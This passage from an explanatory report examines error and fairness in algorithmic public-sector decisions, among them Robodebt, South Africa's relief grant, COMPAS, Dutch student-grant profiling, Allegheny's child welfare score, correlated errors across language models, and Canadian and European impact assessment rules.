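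Averaging income is most misleading for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. A trained model could make the same mistake if its developer gave it average income as a feature and used Robodebt's findings as labels. It would learn that irregular work predicts debt, and testing it against the same findings would not reveal the mistake.

### South Africa's relief grant

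South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to roughly 8 million people. To qualify, a person must have less than R624 a month, which is below the food poverty line of R855 reported in allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

The agency automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Someone who borrows R400 for electricity and receives R300 from a sister for a funeral would appear to have an income of R700, which is over the limit.

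In April 2022 the government made applications online-only and let the bank check override other records. Rejected applicants could appeal but not submit new evidence, so they could not explain that a deposit was a loan. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, according to Twala's judgment (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

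Error does not account for all of those 5.3 million people. The government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so many of them no longer qualified. Others may not have managed to apply, since the number of applications also fell by almost half.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court and argued on appeal that the database checks wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that the agency rejects 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures. When an appeal repeats the same check without new evidence, a high rejection rate doesn't show whether the first decisions were right.

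In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the Treasury's warning that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate covers a more generous grant as well as the correction of mistakes.

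The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has put its plan for a permanent income support scheme on hold until the court rules.

Wrongly paying an applicant costs the state R370, and wrongly refusing one costs the applicant the same amount. That amount is trivial to the treasury, but it is more than 40% of what a person needs for food. On any sensible reading of the cost rule, the agency should therefore refuse only when it is fairly sure the applicant doesn't qualify.

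### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people to live at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgement to set the hours of care. The state then introduced a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours.

Many people lost hours of care although their condition had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who visited her could not change the result. A lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that in most cases reduced people's hours. In another case, a person's foot had been amputated, so the assessor recorded no foot problems.

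A state judge barred the formula in 2018 because the department had adopted it without proper public notice. The ruling did not settle how many hours of care anyone needed. The formula did remove differences between nurses, some of whom may have been too generous, but a later correction can't undo a fall or a night without help.

### What losing a benefit does

Researchers can rarely measure the effects of wrongful refusals directly, because they don't know which refusals were wrong, but they can measure what happens when people lose a benefit for any reason.

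Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022) studied how losing disability payments affected crime among young Americans. A 1996 reform made those who turned 18 after a certain date much more likely to lose their payments than those who turned 18 just before it. Because the two groups were otherwise alike, later differences between them were probably due to the lost payments. Losing the payments increased the number of criminal charges by 20% over the next two decades, mostly for offences that bring in money, such as theft. The yearly chance of imprisonment rose by 60%. The cost of police, courts and prisons cancelled out nearly all of what the government saved.

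Many of these people no longer qualified for payments under the new rules, so the study is not about mistakes. Still, it suggests that when an agency counts the money it saves by refusing people, another department may have to spend that money.

### Missed cases

Someone who is wrongly accused can appeal, sue or talk to a reporter, but nobody appeals against a missed case. The victims may not know that an office could have helped them, and a small child can't complain.

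Victoria Climbié was eight when she died in London in 2000 after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the woman's partner. A public inquiry found 12 occasions when social workers, doctors or police could have intervened. The case, which involved no algorithm, became known only because she died, and most abuse never leads to an inquiry. Surveys give a rough idea of how common abuse is. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated in 2020 that about one in five adults in England and Wales had suffered some form of abuse before the age of 16. That figure includes emotional abuse and witnessing violence at home, so many of these cases would not have justified taking a child into care.

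The victims of organised fraud are even harder to see. Criminals stole between $100 billion and $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15% of the total paid, according to an official estimate that Gilman cites. That is roughly $750 to $1,000 per American household. Few households noticed the loss, though people whose identities the criminals had used could suffer more directly.

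Missed fraud can also hurt honest claimants. After a large fraud in Minnesota came to light, the federal government froze child care and welfare funds in other states that had no connection with the crimes. An agency that misses too much fraud may also lose the public support it needs to provide generous benefits.

This doesn't mean agencies should accuse individuals on weaker evidence. The pandemic gangs used stolen identities and automated programs to file claims in several states at once. A model trained to find mistakes in ordinary people's claims would use different signals, such as changes in rent or household size. Lowering its threshold would flag many more ordinary claimants and might catch hardly any gangs. Identity checks are a more direct answer, although they can also lead to wrongful refusals.

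### The argument for leniency

Many people think that when a public authority can't avoid mistakes, it should prefer mistakes in the claimant's favour. The case for this rests on three premises:

1. The state has exceptional power. It can stop someone's income or seize their wages, often before any court has looked at the evidence, so it should be surer of its facts than a private person needs to be.
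2. The claimant has no alternative. A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but someone who loses a public benefit can't get it elsewhere. The state can spread the cost of a wrong payment over millions of taxpayers.
3. Whoever makes an accusation should prove it. The authority has the staff and most of the records, while the claimant may not even know what she has supposedly done.

If all three hold, a false accusation is worse than an equally large wrong payment, and the cost rule gives a threshold above 50%.

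The premises fit benefit cases well. Michigan took tax refunds from people who had never seen the accusation, South Africans could not apply for their grant anywhere else, and Dutch parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what was missing from their files.

But the second premise depends on taxpayers bearing the cost of leniency. If an agency has a fixed budget, a wrong payment may instead leave less money for another poor person on a waiting list. The Dutch compensation scheme gave parents the benefit of the doubt after the authorities had denied it to them for years. If NRC is right about the 20,000 parents, this leniency has cost at least €600 million. That may be a fair price for sparing victims another investigation, but the money had other uses.

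The third premise also has limits. Only the claimant knows certain facts, such as whether she has moved in with a partner. The office can reasonably ask her for evidence about these, provided it says what it needs and gives her time to find it.

### Does the argument work for child protection?

When a child may be in danger, both errors can ruin a life, and leniency to a parent is not leniency to the child.

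The state's power is greatest in child protection, where it can take a child from home, and this is a strong reason for caution. But parents also have power over their children, and an abusive parent keeps that power if the state does nothing. Removal therefore needs a good justification, but it does not follow that wrongly leaving a child at home is a safer mistake than wrongly removing one.

The second premise supports both sides, because a parent can't replace a child and a child can't choose other parents. A child is also less able than any benefit claimant to find help alone. The state can't spread the harm of a missed case over millions of people, because all of it falls on one child.

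The third premise is hard to apply in practice because abuse usually happens in private, and the only witness may be too young or too frightened to describe it. In a benefit case, the office can keep paying while it gathers evidence and lose only some money, but waiting for proof of abuse may mean leaving the child with an abuser.

Research on foster care shows why neither error is preferable in every case. Doyle (2007) studied children in Illinois, and Gross and Baron (2022) studied children in Michigan. In both states, families were assigned investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators recommended removal more readily than others. Both studies used this variation to isolate the effect of removal in borderline cases, where one investigator would have removed the child and another would not.

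In Illinois, the removed children did worse, with more delinquency and teenage births and lower earnings. In Michigan, they suffered less further maltreatment and did better at school. The difference may be because most of the Michigan children went home within a couple of years, and their parents often improved in the meantime. So which error does more harm in a borderline case can depend on what the authority does with a child after removal, which no risk score measures.

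Courts demand more certainty for more drastic steps. In the United States, a social worker can visit a family after a plausible report, but a court needs "clear and convincing" evidence to permanently end a parent's rights. Weighing errors by the harm they do supports this difference, because a needless visit usually does far less harm than a needless adoption.

A visit still does some harm, particularly when visits are common. One estimate from 2017 is that 37% of American children go through a child protection investigation before they turn 18. A model that helps call workers choose which reports to investigate should therefore have a fairly low threshold, but whoever sets it should take the harm of needless visits into account. The authority should never remove a child on the basis of the score alone, since the visit is its chance to find out whether the model was right.

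## Errors that fall on one group or repeat across many cases

The cost rule counts errors one at a time, so 1,000 false accusations add up to the same harm whether they are spread across the population or all fall on one ethnic minority. It also treats refusing 1,000 people once each the same as refusing 200 people five times each. Many people think such patterns matter in themselves.

### Equally precise, unequally wrong

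The best-known dispute about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, the commercial risk score for defendants. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the score flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. Yet a flag was about equally likely to be right for both groups:

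| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that the score predicted equally well for both groups. ProPublica, which had made the charge in its investigation, used the same data and agreed that precision was the same, at about 60%, but thought the difference in wrongful flags mattered more in judging fairness.

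Technical objections don't remove the gap. Some critics thought the threshold, a score above 4 out of 10, was too low and suggested 7, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports a large gap at 7 too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how the journalists assembled their data. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%, so the first two lines of the table are probably too high, but it hardly affects the two error rates.

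### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that a gap in error rates like this is unavoidable when a score is equally precise for two groups with different base rates.

Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Let $FNR$ be the false negative rate, the share of real cases that the model misses. It then correctly flags $Np(1-FNR)$ people. Let $PPV$ (positive predictive value) be the precision. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false ones, so a precision of 60% means two false flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the $N(1-p)$ innocent people gives the false positive rate, $FPR$:

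$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and $FNR$ but different values of $p$, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a model catches 60% of wrong claims in each of two groups, with a precision of 60%:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 120 | 60 |
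| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800, or 10% | 40 of 900, or 4.4% |

A flagged claim is equally likely to be wrong in both groups, but an honest claimant in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The office could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 50 more honest people in the second group, but this would help nobody and reduce precision there to 40%. Or it could raise the threshold for the first group and miss more of that group's wrong claims. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags an honest claimant.

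With the COMPAS figures, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly the rates the journalists found.

The formula doesn't justify every gap, though. Its $p$ comes from the records, and arrest records may exaggerate the difference between Black and white reoffending. The present gap also isn't necessarily the smallest possible, since a more accurate model could reduce false positives in both groups. An agency that attributes a gap to different base rates should first measure those rates with random checks. In Sweden's random sample, women made mistakes no more often than men.

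### What each measure protects

Flores and other critics of the COMPAS investigation preferred a further measure, *calibration*, which requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group. Each measure suits someone in a different position:

| What is equal between groups | Whom it mainly protects | Who has favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of each score (calibration) | Officials who rely on the score | Flores |
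| Precision | Flagged people, because a flag is equally strong evidence against everyone | Northpointe |
| False positive and false negative rates | Innocent people, and people who suffer when the agency misses a case | Angwin and colleagues |
| Share of the group flagged | Groups that would otherwise face more checks | Some employers and universities, or the laws that bind them |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | Groups that would otherwise bear more needless checks | Amsterdam |

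Chouldechova considers it hard to justify flagging the same share of each group as high risk when predicting reoffending, and shows that unequal false positive rates lead directly to unequal punishment. If everyone with a risk score above the threshold spent an extra year in jail, the average extra time for people in each group who would not reoffend would be that group's false positive rate multiplied by one year. With the COMPAS rates, that average is about 11 weeks longer for Black defendants than for white defendants.

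Equal precision would do little to help those defendants. But a judge who knew that a high score was weaker evidence against white defendants would have good reason to give it less weight in their cases. For benefit checks, false positive rates deserve the most attention, because most claimants are honest and the agency controls how likely they are to be investigated needlessly.

### When the selection itself is the wrong

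In the dispute over Dutch student grants, one reason for cancelling decisions was that DUO's hand-written profile had flagged students with a non-European background far more often than others. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, caseworkers then selected students using further criteria, such as the size of their homes, which probably added to the disparity.

Investigators could visit a selected student's home unannounced and question the neighbours. If DUO concluded that the student lived with their parents, it reclaimed the extra grant and could add a fine. The law had also lowered the standard of proof DUO had to meet.

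The government apologised in March 2024. In October a district court annulled DUO's decision to withdraw a student's grant, because a discriminatory profile had led to the investigation. The following month the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the system and compensate the students.

The reversal therefore covers students who had broken the rules as well as those whom DUO wrongly accused. If DUO had checked two guilty students only because they were in vocational education, and ignored an equally guilty university student, both accusations would be true, but it would be unfair that only the vocational students had to answer for the offence. A count of false positives would not reflect this unfairness, so the pattern can be a wrong in its own right.

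Amnesty International also objects to the stigma of treating vocational students as likely cheats. The stigma can affect students DUO never visits, and might deter some from claiming a grant they are entitled to. Nobody has measured how often that happened.

Amnesty International reports similar discriminatory systems in France and Denmark. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the family benefits agency from using its risk score. They object that the score counts low income and unemployment against people. Both might predict errors, since someone whose income changes every month has to report it more often and has more chances to make a mistake. If so, the court would have to decide whether a useful prediction justifies investigating poor people more often.

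### What Britain has disclosed about Universal Credit

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions tested its machine learning system for vetting Universal Credit payments in February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the results, which the department released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. For every characteristic it analysed, the department found statistically significant disparities in whom the system referred for checks and in the outcomes. The characteristics included age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department did not analyse race, sex or religion.

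The department had blacked out so much that readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse, or whether the system wrongly selected disabled people more or less often than others. It said it did this to stop people from gaming the system. But a fraudster could not use an overall false positive rate for disabled people to work out which features to fake.

A significant disparity doesn't prove unfairness, because the groups may have different base rates. The department expected more referrals of disabled people and people over 25, who tend to receive larger payments. Larger payments make errors in their claims more expensive but don't make them more likely. An outsider would need each group's base rate, precision and number of flags to judge the system.

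The department saw no "immediate concerns" because a human always makes the decision. The evidence on human review showed that it can prevent some wrongful decisions but not the needless checks. The analysis, which the department planned to repeat every quarter, also did not mention automation bias.

### One flaw or a thousand mistakes

Errors can also form a pattern when they all have the same cause. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year. The refusals might come from 200 officials who each make five unrelated mistakes, or they might all come from a program that misreads the payslips of one large employer.

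Someone wrongly refused by an official can apply again and will probably reach another who gets it right, but the program will refuse the same person every time. The South African grant applicants whose appeals repeated the original database check had this problem. The people the program wrongly refuses may also all need help at once, and if they work for the same employer, their friends and relatives may have lost money too and have none to lend.

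The usual reply is that a repeated error is easier to find and correct once someone looks. Suppose the agency refuses 20,000 people and experts re-examine 100 of the refusals, chosen at random. They will find about five mistakes whether officials or a program made the decisions. The officials' mistakes will have little in common, while the program's will all involve the same kind of payslip. The agency can then correct the program, search its files for everyone with that kind of payslip and pay them. It would have to reread nearly 20,000 files to find the rest of the officials' mistakes.

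A program is also easier to test than an official, since anyone with access can enter an invented payslip and see the result. Sending an invented application to one official shows only what that official did that day.

But agencies often don't look for these errors, or ignore signs of them. DUO used its profile for 11 years, although staff and lawyers had raised concerns. Late correction does less for people who lost care than for people who lost money that the agency can repay. A trained model is also harder to correct than a payslip rule, because the flaw may be spread over thousands of adjustable numbers. Retraining the model can move the errors to other people, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

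### Refused by every office

Repetition is most serious when the same person suffers it each time. Suppose 100,000 people qualify for help from each of five offices, and each office wrongly refuses 10% of them. The total is 50,000 wrongful refusals however they are distributed:

| | Offices make independent mistakes | Offices share one model |
|---|---|---|
| People refused at least once | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
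| People refused by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

If the offices are homeless shelters, a person needs only one acceptance, so a shared model that rejects the same people everywhere is far worse. If the offices pay five separate benefits, the total amount lost is the same, but losing a fifth benefit usually hurts more than losing the first. If the error is a fraud accusation and a single accusation is enough to ruin someone, independent mistakes would ruin about four times as many people as a shared model would.

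Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenization* and measure it as

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every model fails}}{\text{product of the models' separate failure rates}}$$

A value of 1 is what chance would produce. The shared model in the example has a value of 10,000.

Different models can fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people, and in the other, each learned from different people in the same survey. Error rates were nearly identical between the two versions, but models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often, although this difference was not consistent in every test.

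The pattern was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups. An auditor who compares only groups could find no problem even if the same people get bad outcomes everywhere.

Sharing a *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch. So two offices that buy from the same supplier won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

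### Different models, same mistakes

Buying models from different suppliers only partly protects against repeated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

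*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern for forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training text could explain this, but the study didn't test the cause.

Some of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are harder than others, two models will fail together more often than chance predicts. Two careful officials working independently would also tend to make mistakes on the same difficult files. How much agreement is excessive depends on how much one expects from independent judges.

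Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the employers shared one model, 75% would get none, because every employer would pick the same people. Some of the applicants rejected by every employer may have been unsuitable for the job.

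Sharing looked better in a second simulation, where each employer had one job to fill and moved down its list if its first choice went elsewhere. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. Sharing also helped people who could send only a few applications. With random choices, someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but with a shared model only about twice as likely.

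This second result could apply to public housing, where a flat refused to one family goes to another. It doesn't apply to a benefit that everyone who qualifies should receive, because a wrongful refusal then saves the government money but helps no other applicant.

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the organisations that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decisions can become worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one user's judgement, because the users lose the benefit of independent opinions. An appeals office that reruns the original model loses this benefit entirely, and using another company's model may not restore much of it. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded others, it often marked wrong answers as right because it had made the same mistakes.

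### Algorithms and judges in New York

Officials can also share a prejudice, but they rarely apply it uniformly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant whom one firm rejected out of prejudice therefore had a better chance elsewhere. This variation is an advantage of human decisions, but a biased model may still do less harm if officials make many more errors.

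*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison for New York judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is again the problem of selective labels.

Their solution uses the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers know the outcomes. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, its selection was better than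 the strict judges'.

In a broader simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. These larger estimates are less certain than the direct comparison because the researchers had to estimate how people whom judges had jailed would behave if the algorithm released them.

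An algorithm can make better predictions than judges and still discriminate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, also used New York bail data, but asked how an algorithm would treat Black and white defendants who would behave identically if released. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by extending the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges. For example, if misconduct among released defendants is 15% for judges who release 70% of people, 18% for those who release 80% and 21% for those who release 90%, it should be about 24% if everyone were released.

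An algorithm that recommended whether to release defendants did not use race, yet it recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference explained 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. It doesn't mean the algorithm was worse than the judges, who may have discriminated too.

The judges also differ. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. If the mistakes are concentrated among some judges, an algorithm could help most by advising those judges, and replacing the others with it might gain little.

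### The Allegheny child welfare score

The New York studies simulated what an algorithm would do, whereas Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one since August 2016. Its Family Screening Tool scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to investigate. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the system recommends an investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline. The investigators who visit the family don't see the score.

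The label records whether a court removes the child from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes this as a measure of serious safety problems. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objects that the tool predicts what the agency will do and treats that as a sign of harm to the child. If the agency has removed Black children too readily, the label will carry that bias into the scores.

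*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. In the highest risk group, where investigation is the default recommendation, it closed 65% of the gap. The racial gap in removals also narrowed, by about half, although the estimate using abuse reports as a comparison group was only weakly significant.

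The table shows errors as a share of all neglect reports about each group:

| Error | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child removed within six months | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Investigation, but no child removed within six months | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigation, but no allegation confirmed | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

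Both kinds of error fell for both groups, so the tool reduced total harm on these measures. It did much less to reduce racial inequality, since the gap in missed cases stayed at 1.5 points and the gap in investigations without a removal fell only from 5.8 points to 5.6.

These measures are imperfect because an investigation that doesn't lead to removal may still help a family, and both removal and confirmation depend on the agency's own judgement. The overall gap in investigations widened again after its initial fall, though the improvement in the highest risk group lasted. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

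### Why the Allegheny studies disagree

Cheng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in research presented in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point racial gap in investigations, but the gap was 9 points when workers made the final decision.

Both findings can be true because they use different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers before it existed, and reply that the county never intended to use the tool alone. Together, the studies suggest that the gap was smallest when workers used the tool. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the studies cover different periods and calculate the gap differently.

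Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the news agency AP that the tool was not "decreasing the impact among Black families" and that the county's claims about accuracy and disparity were misleading. His first point can be true even if the racial gap narrows. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes the narrower gap in opened cases to an increase in cases involving white children. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary removals, accepted that the disparity had fallen but objected to how it was reduced.

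Opening more cases against white families is an improvement only if the children needed help. The 22% fall in missed cases among white children suggests that some did. If the county had opened needless cases until the groups were equal, it would also have reduced inequality, but it would have harmed more families.

The two evaluations also differ on whether the tool made workers more consistent. The 2019 evaluation found no such effect among 11 workers. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 workers and found that the workers' racial gaps became more alike. Both samples are too small to settle the question.

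### When a biased model is still an improvement

A model can treat groups unequally and still leave all of them better off. Suppose officials and two possible replacements make these wrongful accusations in groups of equal size:

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Model A | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Model B | 20 | 330 | 350 |

Model A is still biased against the second group, but it makes fewer errors for both groups, so rejecting it because of its bias would hurt the group the rejection is meant to protect. Model B also reduces total errors, but it increases errors for the group that was already worse off. The totals alone would make both models look like improvements.

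Such a table holds the number of checks constant, but an agency with a cheap model may do more of them. If officials investigate 1,000 people a year and 60% are innocent, they investigate 600 innocent people. If they instead investigate 5,000 people selected by a model that is wrong half of the time, they investigate 2,500 innocent people.

Comparing a model with officials also misleads if the records used to judge both contain the officials' own bias, because a fairer model that cleared wrongly accused people would seem to miss fraud.

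Even with accurate records, researchers can compare the model only with officials as they worked at the time. Before 2016, Allegheny's call workers could look up a family's history in the county's data, but they had little guidance on how to use it. They also never learned what happened to the families they investigated or turned away. Guidance and feedback might have improved their decisions without a score, but none of these studies compared the tool with that alternative.

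## How to rank errors by the harm they do

Allegheny's screening tool reduced both missed cases and needless investigations, so the county did not have to decide which mattered more. Agencies can seldom avoid such choices. A benefits office with money for one improvement may have to choose between hearing appeals faster and rewriting a letter that confuses thousands of claimants. The cost rule compares a false positive with a missed case, but this office has to compare several kinds of error at once.

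### Six dimensions of harm

Errors can differ in at least six ways:

- Severity: how bad the error is for one person it strikes.
- Number affected: how many people it strikes in a given period.
- Duration: how long it goes on doing harm.
- Reversibility: how far the agency could restore the person to the position they would have been in.
- Chance of correction: how likely it is that someone notices the error and puts it right.
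- Concentration on people with few reserves: the share of victims who have little money, health or help to fall back on.

How long an error lasts is easy to confuse with whether its harm can be reversed. A claimant who waits three months for a payment may recover completely once it arrives, while a disabled man who spends one night without his carer may fall and never walk again.

A reversible error may also go uncorrected. An official could cancel a false debt in a minute, but a claimant who doesn't know she can appeal may spend three years paying it off. Even when an agency corrects an error, some damage may remain, for instance if back pay arrives after the landlord has evicted the tenant.

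The same mistake can have very different effects depending on a person's savings. A two-week payment delay is a nuisance to someone with €2,000 in the bank, while someone with €20 may have to borrow at a high interest rate. An agency has to be careful not to count savings twice. If it bases its severity score on what typically happens to the people an error affects, the score already reflects their lack of savings.

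### Canada: one score for a whole system

Canadian federal departments must assess any system that makes or supports decisions about individual clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the total puts the system in one of four levels. The last two columns of this table come from the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

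| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A human |

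The descriptions of the levels refer to severity, duration and reversibility, but the score also covers much else. Questions about the effects on people account for only 52 of the 169 points, and questions about data account for 55. A system with the worst possible answers on its effects and the best possible answers everywhere else would score 31%, which would put it in Level II, where it could decide cases without a human. The score is therefore a poor measure of harm alone, although no real system would have such answers.

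Two scoring rules can also lower the result. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has never studied its errors can get a better rating than one that has. And if a department earns at least 80% of the points available for protective measures, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 140 points would drop from 83% to 70%, which would move it from Level IV to Level III. Some of these measures, such as a good appeals process, do reduce harm, but the deduction is the same whether or not they address the system's worst error.

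*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canada has revised the questions and scoring several times, and that the team responsible calls the tool a work in progress.

The level also applies to the system as a whole. One of the published assessments, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine learning model that sorts a backlog of unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation, so that officers first see the cases that matter most to claimants or to the programme. Such a model can leave a claimant who is owed money at the back of the queue, or waste an officer's time on a trivial case. The department can't use a single level for the model to decide which of these errors to fix first.

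### Europe: separate harms, with no fixed way to combine them

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published a voluntary method, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), that comes closer to ranking individual errors. An agency using it lists each possible harm to each affected group and judges the harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. In HUDERIA, "severity" covers the first three, which is broader than the meaning used here.

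Assessors also consider who would suffer most, since vulnerable people often find it harder to recover. The four variables do not include a separate measure of the chance that someone will notice an error.

HUDERIA lets the authorities decide how to combine the four judgements. They may use numbers, a grid or written rules. HUDERIA suggests, but does not require, that they consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. Two agencies could therefore both follow the method and still rank the same errors in opposite orders.

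The EU's AI Act will make some assessment compulsory. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the relevant article, it has to describe:

1. how the agency will use the system
2. how long and how often it will do so
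3. which groups the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU had planned an earlier date but amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft questionnaire for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

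An agency could complete all six parts without saying which harm is worst. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) argues that a questionnaire alone can't capture a system's context, and that assessors also need a way to measure risk.

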